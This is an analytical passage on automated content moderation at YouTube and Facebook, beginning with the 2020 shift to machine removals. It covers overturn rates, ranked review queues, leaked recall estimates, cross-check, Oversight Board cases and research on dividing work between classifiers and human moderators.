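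The 2019 counts come from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*, and the 2020 appeal figures come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The 2019 column is not strictly comparable with the other two, and its counts are probably too high, because they predate two changes Google made in June 2020. Google stopped counting appeals against actions other than removal, such as age restrictions, and corrected some removals it had wrongly recorded as reinstated, according to its *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

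### Why a 50% overturn rate does not mean that half the removals were wrong

The overturn rate doubled in one quarter, which is strong evidence that YouTube was making more wrong removals. The rate can't show how many, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals and those who appealed were not a random sample. Someone who has lost a video about their own child, for example, may well be more likely to appeal than a spammer who uploads thousands of videos.

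The counts alone set only very wide limits on the share of removals that were wrong. If YouTube was right to reinstate the 161,000 videos, at least 1.4% of the quarter's removals were wrong. If every removal that was not appealed was also wrong, the share was 98.6%.

An assumption about who appeals narrows this down. Let w be the share of removals that are wrong. Suppose that uploaders appeal k times as often after a wrong removal as after a correct one, and that reviewers judge every appeal correctly. Wrong and correct removals then appear among the appeals in the ratio kw to 1 − w. If o is the overturn rate,

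o/(1 − o) = k × w/(1 − w)

The left side was about 1/3 in the first quarter and 1 in the second. The table shows what this implies for three values of k.

| How often uploaders appeal wrong removals, compared with correct ones | Wrong removals, first quarter | Wrong removals, second quarter | Number in second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often (k = 1) | 25% | 50% | 5.7 million |
| 10 times as often | 3.2% | 9.1% | 1.0 million |
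| 30 times as often | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.4 million |

So the same overturn rate could mean 400,000 wrong removals or nearly six million. The change between quarters is easier to interpret because, if k stayed the same, the odds that a removal was wrong tripled, whatever the value of k.

But k may well have changed. Appeals remained just under 3% of removals, but successful appeals rose from 0.7% of removals to 1.4%, while unsuccessful ones fell from 2.0% to 1.4%. The suspension of most strikes could explain the fall in unsuccessful appeals, because uploaders who knew they had broken a rule now had less to gain from appealing. If uploaders with a good case kept appealing as often as before, the share of wrong removals roughly doubled rather than tripled.

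YouTube said that in a normal quarter its reviewers cleared "millions" of videos that its automated systems had flagged. In the last quarter of 2019, it removed nearly 5.3 million videos that those systems had flagged first. If reviewers cleared at least two million others, then at least 27% of the flagged videos that they reviewed didn't break the rules. Had YouTube removed everything its systems flagged in the spring of 2020, it would probably have made millions of wrong removals. YouTube didn't say that it removed everything flagged, but the number of wrong removals could still have been many times higher than the 161,000 reinstatements.

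Later figures from other Google services show that an overturn rate and an error rate can differ widely. In the first half of 2025, Google Shopping reversed 71% of the automated decisions for which it closed an appeal from an EU seller. These made up less than 0.05% of all its automated decisions, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). On Google Maps, 61% of complaints that ended in a decision succeeded, but people who checked a random sample of contributions found that the automated system had judged 88% correctly. That sample also includes contributions that Maps accepted, so the two figures don't measure the same decisions. An outsider would need a random sample of a platform's removals to estimate how many were wrong, and YouTube published no such sample for 2020.

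The overturn rate also says nothing about missed violations. A platform could bring it down to zero by removing only the most obvious cases.

### Facebook acts on less suicide and child abuse content

Some of Facebook's figures for the same quarter rose and others fell. The table combines counts of the posts Facebook acted on, taken from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* and The Next Web's *Facebook blames COVID-19 for reduced action on suicide, self-injury* (2020).

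| Posts acted on | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1 million | 479,400 | −52% |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | +308% |

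Facebook attributed the falls in actions to having fewer reviewers. People posting less of this material could also explain them, but Facebook did not suggest this, and no company has an obvious motive to blame itself for failing to remove child abuse images. Action on child nudity and sexual exploitation halved on Instagram but, according to Gizmodo, rose on Facebook itself.

The falls probably happened because there were too few moderators, and posts awaiting review stay up by default. YouTube instead let its software remove videos awaiting review. For suicide and self-injury, Facebook seems to have kept relying on people for many decisions, so it removed fewer posts when it lost reviewers. It may have had good reason to avoid wider automated removal for these posts, since a classifier can easily confuse someone encouraging self-harm with someone asking for help or describing their recovery.

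Facebook said in a statement reported by International Business Times that it had still "prioritized and took action on the most harmful content" in these categories. If so, the posts it missed were less harmful on average than those it removed, and the harm rose by less than the counts suggest. But Facebook published nothing that would let outsiders check this. It reported in its data sheet for the quarter that suicide and self-injury content made up less than 0.05% of views. Because that figure is only an upper limit, the share could have doubled from 0.02% to 0.04% without changing it.

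Hate speech was different because Facebook already removed some of it automatically and was improving its detection in several languages at the time. The proactive rate rose from 89% to about 95%. Together with the totals, these rates imply that Facebook acted on about 1.1 million posts after a user report in the first quarter and 1.2 million in the second, so almost all of the increase came from posts that Facebook found before users reported them.

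Nobody knows how many of those extra 12.9 million removals were wrong. Facebook had suspended most appeals, and Gizmodo reported that almost nobody could contest a decision in the second quarter. With so few appeals, Facebook was bound to restore few posts on appeal, however many mistakes it had made. YouTube's higher overturn rate does not necessarily mean that it made more mistakes, because it still had an appeals process that could reveal them.

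### Criticism and defence

Civil liberties groups largely accepted that companies had to protect their workers, but worried that the emergency increase in automated moderation would become permanent. In April 2020 EFF argued that it had to be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. The same month, a coalition that included the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, asked platforms to preserve data on what they removed during the pandemic so that researchers could study it later.

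By these standards, YouTube did better than Facebook. It warned that it would make more mistakes, kept appeals open, assigned extra staff to them, and published the results. Facebook also warned of mistakes, but it removed the main remedy for them while more than doubling its removals of hate speech.

Suspending strikes protected YouTube channels but did not restore removed videos. An appeal could restore a video, but only if the uploader knew about the process and thought it worth the trouble. Even then, a news or political video restored weeks later may have lost its audience.

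Accepting lower accuracy on violent extremism was especially risky because footage that documents a war crime can look much like a video that celebrates one. Google acknowledged in its 2025 EU report that algorithms cannot always distinguish terrorist propaganda from human rights footage. YouTube defended its choice by saying it had put the safety of its community first, which is reasonable if a missed extremist video does much more harm than a wrong removal. However, the company did not say how much more harm it had assumed, or how far accuracy on extremism had fallen. The fall in accuracy cannot be worked out from the overall overturn rate either, because that rate combines extremism with spam, nudity and everything else.

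### How good a natural experiment was it?

Researchers can rarely observe what happens when a large platform suddenly loses its moderators, because companies usually cut staff for reasons connected with their technology or finances. In March 2020 the cause was the pandemic, which makes the episode more informative than most, although several other things changed at the same time.

The thresholds mattered most. YouTube lowered its standards for removal because it had lost reviewers, so its figures combine the effects of the shortage and the company's response to it. Facebook's falls in suicide and self-injury content are probably closer to the effect of the shortage alone.

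What people posted also changed. They were at home and online more, and platforms now had to police Covid-19 misinformation. Facebook put warning labels on about 98 million pieces of it in the second quarter, according to Axios. YouTube's extra child safety removals included videos of dares and challenges that might endanger minors, and children stuck at home may have uploaded more of these.

The first quarter is also a poor baseline because it included about two weeks of the new arrangements. WARC describes the quarter's 6.1 million removals as roughly two million below normal for YouTube. Compared with a normal quarter of about eight million, the rise to 11.4 million is about 40%, rather than 87%.

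Facebook's suicide and self-injury figures have a similar problem. Facebook acted on 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019 and 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, a fall of 66%. Acting on no posts after 16 March would explain a fall of only about 18%. Something other than the loss of moderators must have caused most of the first-quarter fall, and it may also have contributed to the further fall in the second quarter.

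The share of removed YouTube videos that nobody had watched fell from 80.5% in the second quarter of 2019 to 64.7% in the fourth. It was 42% in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Much of the decline came before the lockdown and the shift to automated removal, so neither fully explains the low figure.

Comparisons within a single company avoid some of these problems. All of YouTube's policy areas lost reviewers in the same weeks, but removals more than tripled in the areas where YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, while total removals less than doubled. YouTube removed 3.8 million videos for child safety in the second quarter. If removals tripled across that whole category, it accounts for nearly half of the total increase. The lower standard is the most obvious reason for the difference,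 although the extra videos of children's dares may have contributed.

Facebook also lost reviewers for all types of content, but its enforcement rose for hate speech and fell for suicide and self-injury. Which type of error became more common therefore depended on how well software could judge each type of post and what the company decided to do with uncertain cases, not just on the number of moderators. The direction of these changes is fairly well established, but how much wrong removals and missed violations changed is not.

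### Moderators return, but not to every decision

In August 2020 YouTube said it was assigning returning reviewers to the areas where they would have the most impact. The next month its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human moderation because its software had been less precise than people.

The return to the office led to a labour dispute at Facebook. Company employees could stay at home until July 2021, but some contract moderators had to go back in the autumn of 2020. They accused Facebook in an open letter that November of forcing them to risk their lives, and asked it to hire them directly. Facebook replied that it had gone beyond official health guidance. CPL described the moderators' work as essential.

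Rosen said Facebook's second-quarter results showed the importance of human moderators, The Next Web reported. But the company also said it would keep using software to choose which posts moderators should review first, and in 2023 it was still leaving some user reports without human review.

YouTube's record quarter in 2020 no longer looks exceptional. YouTube removed about 11 million videos between April and June 2026, according to IANS's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026). Quarterly totals vary considerably, from 12.1 million in the third quarter of 2025 to about 8.6 million in the fourth. The first figure comes from the Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals*, and the second comes from subtracting it from the 20.7 million that Google's *Transparency Center* gives for the second half of that year.

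Automated systems first flagged 98.6% of the videos YouTube removed in spring 2026, up from about 90% at the end of 2019, though moderators may still check flagged videos. YouTube had the equivalent of more than 8,600 full-time moderators worldwide in June 2025, according to its EU report.

YouTube removed about 7.5 million videos for child safety in spring 2026, 68% of its removals, compared with 3.8 million in the second quarter of 2020. Child safety is one of the two areas in which YouTube accepted lower accuracy during the pandemic, and it is unclear from the totals whether it still does.

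Reinstatements on YouTube later fell back to about their late-2019 level. YouTube restored 26,483 videos in the third quarter of 2023, a sixth of the number in spring 2020. Google first reported 31,183 for the 2023 quarter, then corrected the figure because of bugs in its reporting system.

More recent figures cover only the EU. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 decisions there after complaints and upheld 193,764, an overturn rate of 56%. Most of the reversals concerned limits on a video's advertising income, and Google warns that the EU data are not directly comparable with its global figures on removals and appeals. The difference from the 50% of 2020 therefore does not show that YouTube's removals had become less accurate.

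It has also become less clear who decides YouTube's appeals. In 2020 the company promised that its teams would look at them. In November 2025, PPC Land reported that several creators had their appeals rejected within minutes and doubted YouTube's assurances that a person had reviewed them.

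## 2020 to 2024: software decides which posts a human sees

In November 2020, while most of its moderators were working from home, Facebook announced that software would set the order in which they saw posts. Until then, they had worked through reports "more or less chronologically", according to a Verge article that Social Media Today quotes. The software ranked posts by how severe the suspected violation was, how widely the post was likely to spread and how likely it was to break a rule.

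Facebook had already partly moved away from reviewing posts in chronological order. Since 2018, its terrorism reviewers had started with the highest-scoring posts, and *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) had described the same three ranking factors in August. In November, according to VentureBeat, Facebook also said that it now pooled user-reported and software-flagged posts, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest. Facebook therefore ranked the posts users reported against everything its classifiers had found.

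Meta says that moderators used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, too many of which concerned minor or clearly innocent posts. Decisions on those posts also did little to improve Meta's classifiers.

### A likely violation that nobody reviews

Suppose four posts arrive in the order shown below, and moderators have time to review two. All four scores fall inside the review band of 0.05 to 0.90 from the earlier example, so the platform would review every post if it had enough moderators. Each post's priority is its score times its severity times its predicted views, a simplified version of a formula that Meta's researchers have published.

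| Invented post, in order of arrival | Score | Severity | Predicted views | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur against a pupil in a school group | 0.80 | 4 | 200 | 640 |
| Spam advert for fake trainers | 0.60 | 1 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Meme that may dehumanise a religious group | 0.50 | 4 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Video that may incite a riot | 0.30 | 10 | 50,000 | 150,000 |

Moderators who review posts in the order they arrive see the slur and the advert. If they use the ranked queue, they see the video and the meme instead, and the slur stays up without review even though it is the most likely of the four posts to break a rule.

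If the scores are calibrated, moderators find an average of 1.4 violations when they review posts in order of arrival and 0.8 when they follow the ranking. But following the ranking prevents about 35,000 views of violating posts, compared with about 3,200 for order of arrival. Ranking can therefore reduce recall, which is based on posts, while improving prevalence, which is based on views.

Prioritizing posts that are likely to go viral makes sense if harm grows with the audience, but it works poorly for bullying, where 200 classmates may be the only audience that matters. VentureBeat reported that Facebook admitted much of the violating material in a Wall Street Journal investigation would have had low priority because it was unlikely to go viral. Ryan Barnes, a product manager at Facebook, told reporters that every type of violation would "still receive some substantial human review", but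 this did not guarantee that a person would review any particular post.

### QUEST: what happens when reviewers are almost fully occupied

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to plan its review system. The company wanted to predict the effects of hiring more reviewers, moving them between queues or changing the ranking. Such changes are slow to reverse, and an experiment on one queue affects others because the same reviewers work on several.

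Standard queueing theory couldn't give the answer either, because it assumes a steady flow of work and a "well-provisioned" system, meaning one in which reviewers can roughly keep up. Makhijani and colleagues state that neither assumption held at Facebook.

QUEST replays past review jobs through simulated queues. For each job it has the classifier's score, the moderator's verdict, the time the review took and the number of views the post gained while it waited. It also has the reviewers' schedules and languages. An analyst can change one of these, run the same period again and compare the results.

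In one small example, Facebook considers giving a queue to reviewers in Texas instead of those in India and the Philippines. Reviewer hours stay at 1,660, but the work rises from 1,601 hours to 1,653, which reduces spare hours from 59 to 7. The average time from a job's arrival to a decision rises about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. In the simplest queueing model, average delay is inversely proportional to spare capacity, so it would rise about eightfold. Losing 3% of the reviewer hours would remove about as much spare time, so a small staff cut can cause a large delay when moderators are already busy almost all the time.

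Makhijani and colleagues also compared ways of dividing reviewers among three groups of queues, using "review value", roughly the bad experiences a review prevents relative to the effort it takes. Strict ranking, where reviewers finish one group before starting the next, prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce. With more reviewers, reserving 40% of their picks for the middle group and combining the other two worked better, because reviewers then reached valuable posts that strict ranking left until last. The published graphs don't show the real scales, so only the direction of these results is known.

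Another formula in *QUEST* allows the company to favour certain topics:

priority = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that a post concerns civic matters, health or Covid-19, and the company chooses the weights w. With a weight of 4, a post that is certainly about an election ranks as if it had four times its predicted views. In the simulations, weights of about 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in reviews of these topics and modestly reduced coverage of other widely seen posts.

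### The bandit: learning which classifiers to trust

Ranking also requires comparable scores. Meta had many risk models, from classifiers to handwritten rules that looked for particular phrases, and a 0.7 from one could be stronger evidence than a 0.9 from another. Meta had first given each violation type a fixed share of reviewers, then switched to a single model for all types. That model was better overall but less precise on some violations than the specialised models, and it adapted slowly to new trends.

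Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe its replacement. For each model, the system divides the scores into ranges and uses moderators' recent verdicts to estimate how severe the posts in each range turn out to be, counting innocent posts as zero. A post's predicted severity is the highest estimate that any model gives it. The system then uses this to predict its "integrity value":

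integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

When a reviewer becomes free, the system gives them the post whose estimated integrity value is changing fastest. A post stays up if the system neither picks it for review nor removes it automatically, though the system can pick it later if it spreads. The constant gives severe posts with few viewers a better chance of review. In the four-post example, the constant would have to exceed about 66,000 views before the slur displaced the meme.

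The system learns a post's true severity only if a moderator reviews it. Algorithms that learn from such partial feedback are called bandits, and they must make some choices to gather information. This one adds a bonus to its severity estimate for kinds of post on which it has little evidence, so that moderators see some of them. That addresses the blind spot in Lykouris and Weng's simulation, where reviewers never saw one type of harmful post. But the formula multiplies the bonus by the model's score, so a post that every model scores at zero still has no chance of review by this route.

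The estimates update every five minutes, and older verdicts count for less. This helped after the 2021 European football championship final, when people sent Black players racist comments made of emojis that were harmless in other contexts. Engineers quickly wrote a rule to detect those emojis in discussions of football, and the bandit could adjust the rule's weight based on moderators' verdicts.

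Meta compared the bandit with the single model from 9 to 20 August 2021, in a test covering more than 2.1 million reviews. With the same reviewer capacity, the bandit achieved 13% more integrity value. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could have been near zero or about twice the estimate. Avadhanula and colleagues calculate that the single model would have needed 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the bandit, or about 390 full-time jobs at 2,000 hours each.

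Each extra hour spent on a ranked queue should add less value than the one before, so 13% more value should take more than 13% more hours. If so, the comparison covered the work of fewer than 3,000 full-time reviewers, out of about 15,000 at the company.

Integrity value does not penalize wrong removals or credit a moderator for clearing an innocent post. The 13% gain could therefore have come with more wrong removals or fewer, and *QUEST* does not report any measured change in them.

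### User reports closed without review

Avadhanula and colleagues report that Meta's reviewers were judging over 2 million pieces of content a day at the end of 2021. That is about one for every thousand Facebook posts, based on the 60 billion posts a month that Lykouris and Weng cite for 2023. Most posts need no review, but users had reported some of the posts that fell below the cutoff for review.

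King and Gotimer had warned that moderators would be less likely to review low-severity reports about posts that weren't spreading widely. In 2023, Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* found that Facebook was still telling some users that, because of a high volume of reports, "we weren't able to review your report this time". Facebook had started doing this in 2020, when it sent its moderators home. Meta declined to tell Axios how many reports it closed this way.

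The Axios reporter had flagged several anti-transgender comments, and Facebook removed none of them until the reporter contacted its press office. It then removed all but three. The removed comments included at least one that Facebook had declined to review and others that it had judged to be within the rules. A handful of comments on one journalist's page isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but they show that Facebook missed violations both by skipping reviews and by making wrong decisions.

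Reporting a post was already an unreliable way to get it removed before the ranked queue. In an experiment published in January 2020, Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported more than 300 posts that appeared to break Facebook's hate speech rules. Facebook removed about half of them, according to VentureBeat.

Many reports concern posts that break no rule, so there is a reasonable case for skipping some of them. But a report is most useful when the classifier is wrong, and a low classifier score makes people less likely to read it. The Oversight Board describes a Polish post that showed a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag and referred to "curtains that hang themselves", a coded call for transgender people to kill themselves. Meta's software did not detect the coded meaning. The Board pointed out that both the systems that remove posts and the systems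 that rank them for review need to recognise such language. Otherwise, the platform leaves the post up and puts it at the back of the review queue.

In another case, a user reported to Meta that an AI-generated nude image resembling an Indian public figure was pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours because nobody had reviewed it, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). The system also automatically closed the user's appeal. When the Oversight Board took the case, Meta removed the image and disabled the account that had posted it.

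### Demotion instead of a decision

Rosen said in October 2021 that if a post might be hate speech but did not meet the bar for removal, Facebook's software could show it to fewer people. Facebook could also stop recommending Pages, groups and people that regularly posted such material. He defended the high bar, saying that with a lower one Facebook would wrongly remove posts by people describing or condemning the hate speech they had experienced.

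Is demotion better than choosing between removal and no action? Let p, F and M again be the probability of a violation, the cost of a wrong removal and the cost of a missed violation. Suppose demotion cuts a post's views by a share d, and both kinds of harm are proportional to views. Its expected cost is

(1 − d)pM + d(1 − p)F

This is a weighted average of the harm from leaving the post up and the harm from removing it, so demotion can't be better than both unless it has some other advantage. It may hurt an innocent author much less than removal does, since the post stays up and the account gets no strike, or it may limit the damage until a moderator can review the post.

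Not penalizing users also lets repeat offenders stay on the site. According to an internal Facebook report from August 2020, cited by Daily Maverick, 99% of US users who repeatedly posted hate speech and regularly shared misinformation were still active on Facebook.

Demotion is even harder for outsiders to see than removal. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for demoting posts without explanation when it discussed a video of hostages whom Hamas had taken on 7 October 2023. Meta had restored the video behind a warning screen but excluded it from recommendations. People can't contest a demotion they don't know about, so wrong demotions are unlikely to show up in the overturn rate.

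### The leaked estimates of 2021

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data scientist, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in May 2021. Some contained estimates of recall, which the published reports had lacked. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which reprints part of the Wall Street Journal's report, gives two of them. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that Facebook's automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of hate speech. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3–5% for hate speech and 0.6% for violence and incitement.

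The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) contrasted these estimates with Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found. Both can be true because the 94% matches Facebook's proactive rate, which excludes violations that Facebook missed.

The documents are less clear about what the low figures measure. The Journal describes them as shares of views and as the work of automated systems alone. But the 2019 note, as quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, refers to "approximately 2% of the hate speech on the platform". Another document put deletions at under 5% of all hate speech posted and called even that optimistic. If the estimates exclude posts that moderators removed, Facebook's overall recall was higher. Removals after user reports could not have raised it much, because by 2021 Facebook itself found 97% of the hate speech it removed, before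 any user reported it. But moderators may have made the final decision on many posts that software flagged.

Rosen replied that Facebook should be judged on prevalence, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters to 0.05% of views. The company had long preferred this measure because it includes violations that nobody detects or reports (Facebook, 2019). Counting views also makes sense because a violation that nobody sees matters less than one that millions see.

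Even a small share of Facebook's views is a very large number. Facebook first published its hate speech prevalence, the share of views that are of hate speech, in November 2020, when it was about twice the later level. The Anti-Defamation League, a US civil rights group, calculated that this could mean 10 billion views of hate speech a week. Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook replied that the data should not be used to draw conclusions about the average user's experience. The same caution applies to the company's own use of prevalence, since an average can be low while a few targeted groups see a great deal of abuse.

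In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, Rosen (2021) again credited part of the fall in prevalence to changes in the News Feed, which can lower prevalence without more removals. Facebook's figures are therefore good evidence that people saw less hate speech, but there is also evidence, from the leaked estimates, that most of it stayed up. Rosen disputed the conclusions journalists drew from the leaked documents but offered no recall estimate.

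### The 2019 plan to review fewer complaints

The leaked documents also showed that Facebook had wanted to spend less on human review of hate speech before the pandemic. According to *As hate content spiked, cost cuts at Facebook hit its review team*, by Aryan, Mukul and Singh, the company was spending more than $2 million a week on these reviews and planned to cut that by 15% by the end of June 2019.

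An internal Facebook note of 6 August 2019 suggested saving more money by reviewing fewer user reports, fewer posts flagged by software and fewer appeals. About three-quarters of the spending went on posts flagged by users or other outsiders, and Facebook took action on "at best 25%" of those. Thalen, in *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down*, adds that the options included ignoring "benign" complaints and "adding friction to the appeals process". Making appeals harder would also make wrong removals harder to correct and count.

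Facebook told both news organisations that it had not cut the budget for its work against hate speech and had increased the hours its teams spent on it every year. The Journal reported that in 2019 Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since total hours could rise while the hours for complaints fell.

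The Journal also reported that the changes inflated the apparent success of Facebook's AI. Reviewing fewer complaints raises the proactive rate, but it can explain only part of the increase. If user reports had led to twice as many removals in the first quarter of 2020, the rate would have been 79% instead of 89%, still far above the 24% of late 2017.

### Cross-check: human review for selected accounts

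Facebook added human review for some users. Under its cross-check system, or XCheck, which began in 2013, it kept lists of politicians, journalists, celebrities, business partners and others whose posts it particularly wanted to avoid removing by mistake. When software or a moderator decided that one of their posts broke a rule, the post went to more reviewers before Facebook acted.

Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* justifies cross-check by the harm that wrong removals can do to a large account's owner and followers. The lists included human rights defenders whom opponents might target with mass reports. Meta also listed valuable advertisers to protect its revenue.

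A large audience raises F, the harm from a wrong removal, which is a good reason to have a person check the post. It also raises M, because a violation reaches more people. Both are reasons to review the post quickly, and cross-check needed enough reviewers to do that. In 2020, Facebook was reviewing less than 10% of the posts in cross-check, according to an internal report quoted by CBS News. The report concluded that the selected users "can violate our standards without any consequences".

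Media Matters puts the number of protected users at 5.8 million. Meta counted about 660,000 listed users and other entities in October 2021, after it had stopped most employees from adding names. The two figures may use different definitions. By October 2021 Meta had also begun to extend cross-check to ordinary users, using software to choose posts based on how likely a wrong removal was and how much harm it would do. It reviewed several thousand of these cases a day, a fraction of 1% of its daily human reviews.

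The Oversight Board published its opinion on cross-check in December 2022. It criticised the system's lack of transparency and said follower numbers or celebrity should not be the only reason for extra protection, according to Techitcom. It also wanted users to be able to appeal cross-checked decisions to the Board. Meta had fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions, partly answered 11 and left five unanswered. Meta later promised time limits for cross-check reviews and said it would consult civil society groups about whom to list.

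### One wrong decision, copied automatically

In its 2024 paper on automation, the Oversight Board wrote that machines now made most content moderation decisions. It accepted that large platforms need automation and that automation works for much of the job, but found that automation often fails in unusual cases that matter a great deal.

According to the paper, Meta received more than seven million appeals in February 2024 alone from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules. Reviewing them all would have taken about an eighth of that month's human review capacity, at the 2021 rate of two million reviews a day. On the Board's advice, Meta had begun to let users explain themselves when they appealed, and about 80% of these users did so. Of those, a third said they had been joking and a fifth said they had wanted to raise awareness. Such explanations could give a moderator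 or classifier context, though users can lie.

The Colombian police cartoon parodied the force's official crest by showing three officers beating a person on the ground. A reviewer mistakenly added it to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations, and matching software then spread the mistake without using a classifier.

According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a user posted the cartoon in September 2020. Meta removed it 16 months later, when it had three views and no user reports. A post with so few views would have had little chance of reaching a moderator through the ranked queue, but the matching software could check posts regardless of how many people had seen them. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, which the cartoon didn't break either.

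Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this type of bank. If each were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But two people with the same training may well misread the same political cartoon, which would make shared errors more common than that.

Almost all the other users who appealed succeeded, which triggered an alert to Meta's engineers. But a month later, when the Board raised the case, nobody had removed the cartoon from the bank. Meta then restored the remaining posts and reversed the penalties for them.

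Meta did not let the Board publish the total number of removals, arguing that the figure would not accurately reflect the matching system's quality. The Board asked Meta to publish error rates for the banks and to automatically review images whose removal users often appealed successfully. Meta responded in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was in the early stages of testing a "hygiene sweep", which would use appeals to find patterns in wrong removals.

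## 2021 to 2026: experiments on dividing work between model and moderator

Meta's queue favoured posts that would reach many people. Researchers at Google, universities and moderation companies tested other ways to choose what moderators see, mostly on public datasets and often with simulated moderators. In these experiments, they could count the errors that remained after review, a figure platforms rarely publish.

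### Sending the least certain comments

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied which comments a model should send to moderators who have time to review only a fixed share of them. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, they compared the common method of sending the comments with the highest toxicity scores with sending those the model is least certain about, meaning those that score closest to 0.5.

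They trained and tested their models on about 200,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, of which about 10% were toxic. They then tried the models on a million comments from some 50 news sites, of which 2.5% were toxic. If α is the share of comments that moderators review, the accuracy of the whole system is

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + α × review efficiency

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. The formula for the combined accuracy of model and moderators assumes that moderators never err. One standard model was 92.3% accurate on Wikipedia comments. If moderators reviewed 5% of the comments and the model had misjudged 40% of those, combined accuracy would be 94.3%.

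Sending moderators the comments the model was least certain about raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. If that gain held when moderators reviewed 10,000 of a million comments, they would correct about 3,000 more errors in the same time. The effect on the whole system was smaller. Kivlichan and colleagues preferred measures that summarise performance across all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1, and two of these rose by about 0.01 and 0.05. Accuracy would have been misleading, since the standard model scored 96.3% on the news comments, less than it would have scored by flagging nothing. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the review rule still helped more than any of their changes to the model.

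Which rule was more efficient depended on how many comments moderators could review. On the news comments, with standard training, sending moderators the comments scored most toxic became more efficient once they could review about 2% of all the comments. The models made more false alarms than misses, so many high-scoring comments were misclassified.

The best way to choose posts for review depends on what happens to the posts that nobody reviews. If the platform removes those that score above a single threshold and leaves the rest up, a perfect moderator helps most with posts near that threshold. The threshold is F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a wrongful removal and M is the harm from a missed violation, so it is 0.5 if both errors are equally bad and 0.33 if a missed violation is twice as bad. If the platform removes posts only after a moderator reviews them, every unreviewed post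 stays up, so moderators should start with the highest scores, as Facebook's terrorism reviewers did in 2018.

Under either rule, moderators don't see violations that the model confidently scores low. Kivlichan and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, where a model confidently flags reclaimed slurs or replies that condemn abuse. If moderators reviewed only the comments the model was least certain about, they would not correct those wrong removals.

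### Letting people choose where the model acts

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Lai, Carton and colleagues had people decide in advance where to trust a model. A person picks keywords, and the model may act only on comments that contain at least one of them and that it also predicts are toxic. An ordinary keyword filter, such as Reddit's AutoModerator, acts on every comment that contains a chosen keyword.

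The experiment used 240 crowdworkers, 30 in each of eight groups. Four groups worked with Wikipedia comments, the kind on which the model had trained, and four with Reddit comments, which were new to it. For each source, one group wrote ordinary keyword rules without seeing the model's output. The other three groups saw its predictions, and two of those groups also saw explanations of which words it had relied on. Everyone had to choose at least ten keywords and earned a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules caught, minus 10 cents for every 100 non-toxic comments caught.

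On both sites, the participants' rules had higher precision than the model alone. On Wikipedia they also beat ordinary keyword rules, and even "you" worked well as a keyword because the model could distinguish personal attacks from everyday uses of the word. On Reddit, delegating to the model was no better than ordinary keyword rules. The group that saw a list of the model's most-used words did worse, possibly because the list led people to choose a common swear word that also appears in harmless Reddit comments.

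The Reddit result is probably the better guide to practice, since platforms constantly apply models to language that wasn't in their training data. The model's precision on Reddit was only 58%, even at a threshold of 0.93. When Lai and colleagues tried a version in a real Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false alarms.

The experiment also provides little evidence about missed violations. The rules could not catch toxic comments that contained none of the chosen words, and the main measure was precision. Most participants knew little or nothing about content moderation, so experienced moderators might choose better keywords.

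### Learning to defer

The methods described so far choose posts for review based only on the model's weaknesses, while learning to defer also considers the moderator's. The model learns to hand over the cases that a person is likely to judge better and to keep the rest, even when its confidence is low. *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of such methods, gives satire as an example of text that people would be expected to judge better than machines.

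Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) proves that errors are fewest when the model defers exactly those cases in which the human is at least as likely to be right. If reviewers cannot handle all of these cases, the platform should start with the ones where the human's advantage is largest. In the invented example below, wrongly removing a post is as bad as wrongly leaving one up, so without review the platform removes posts that score above 0.5.

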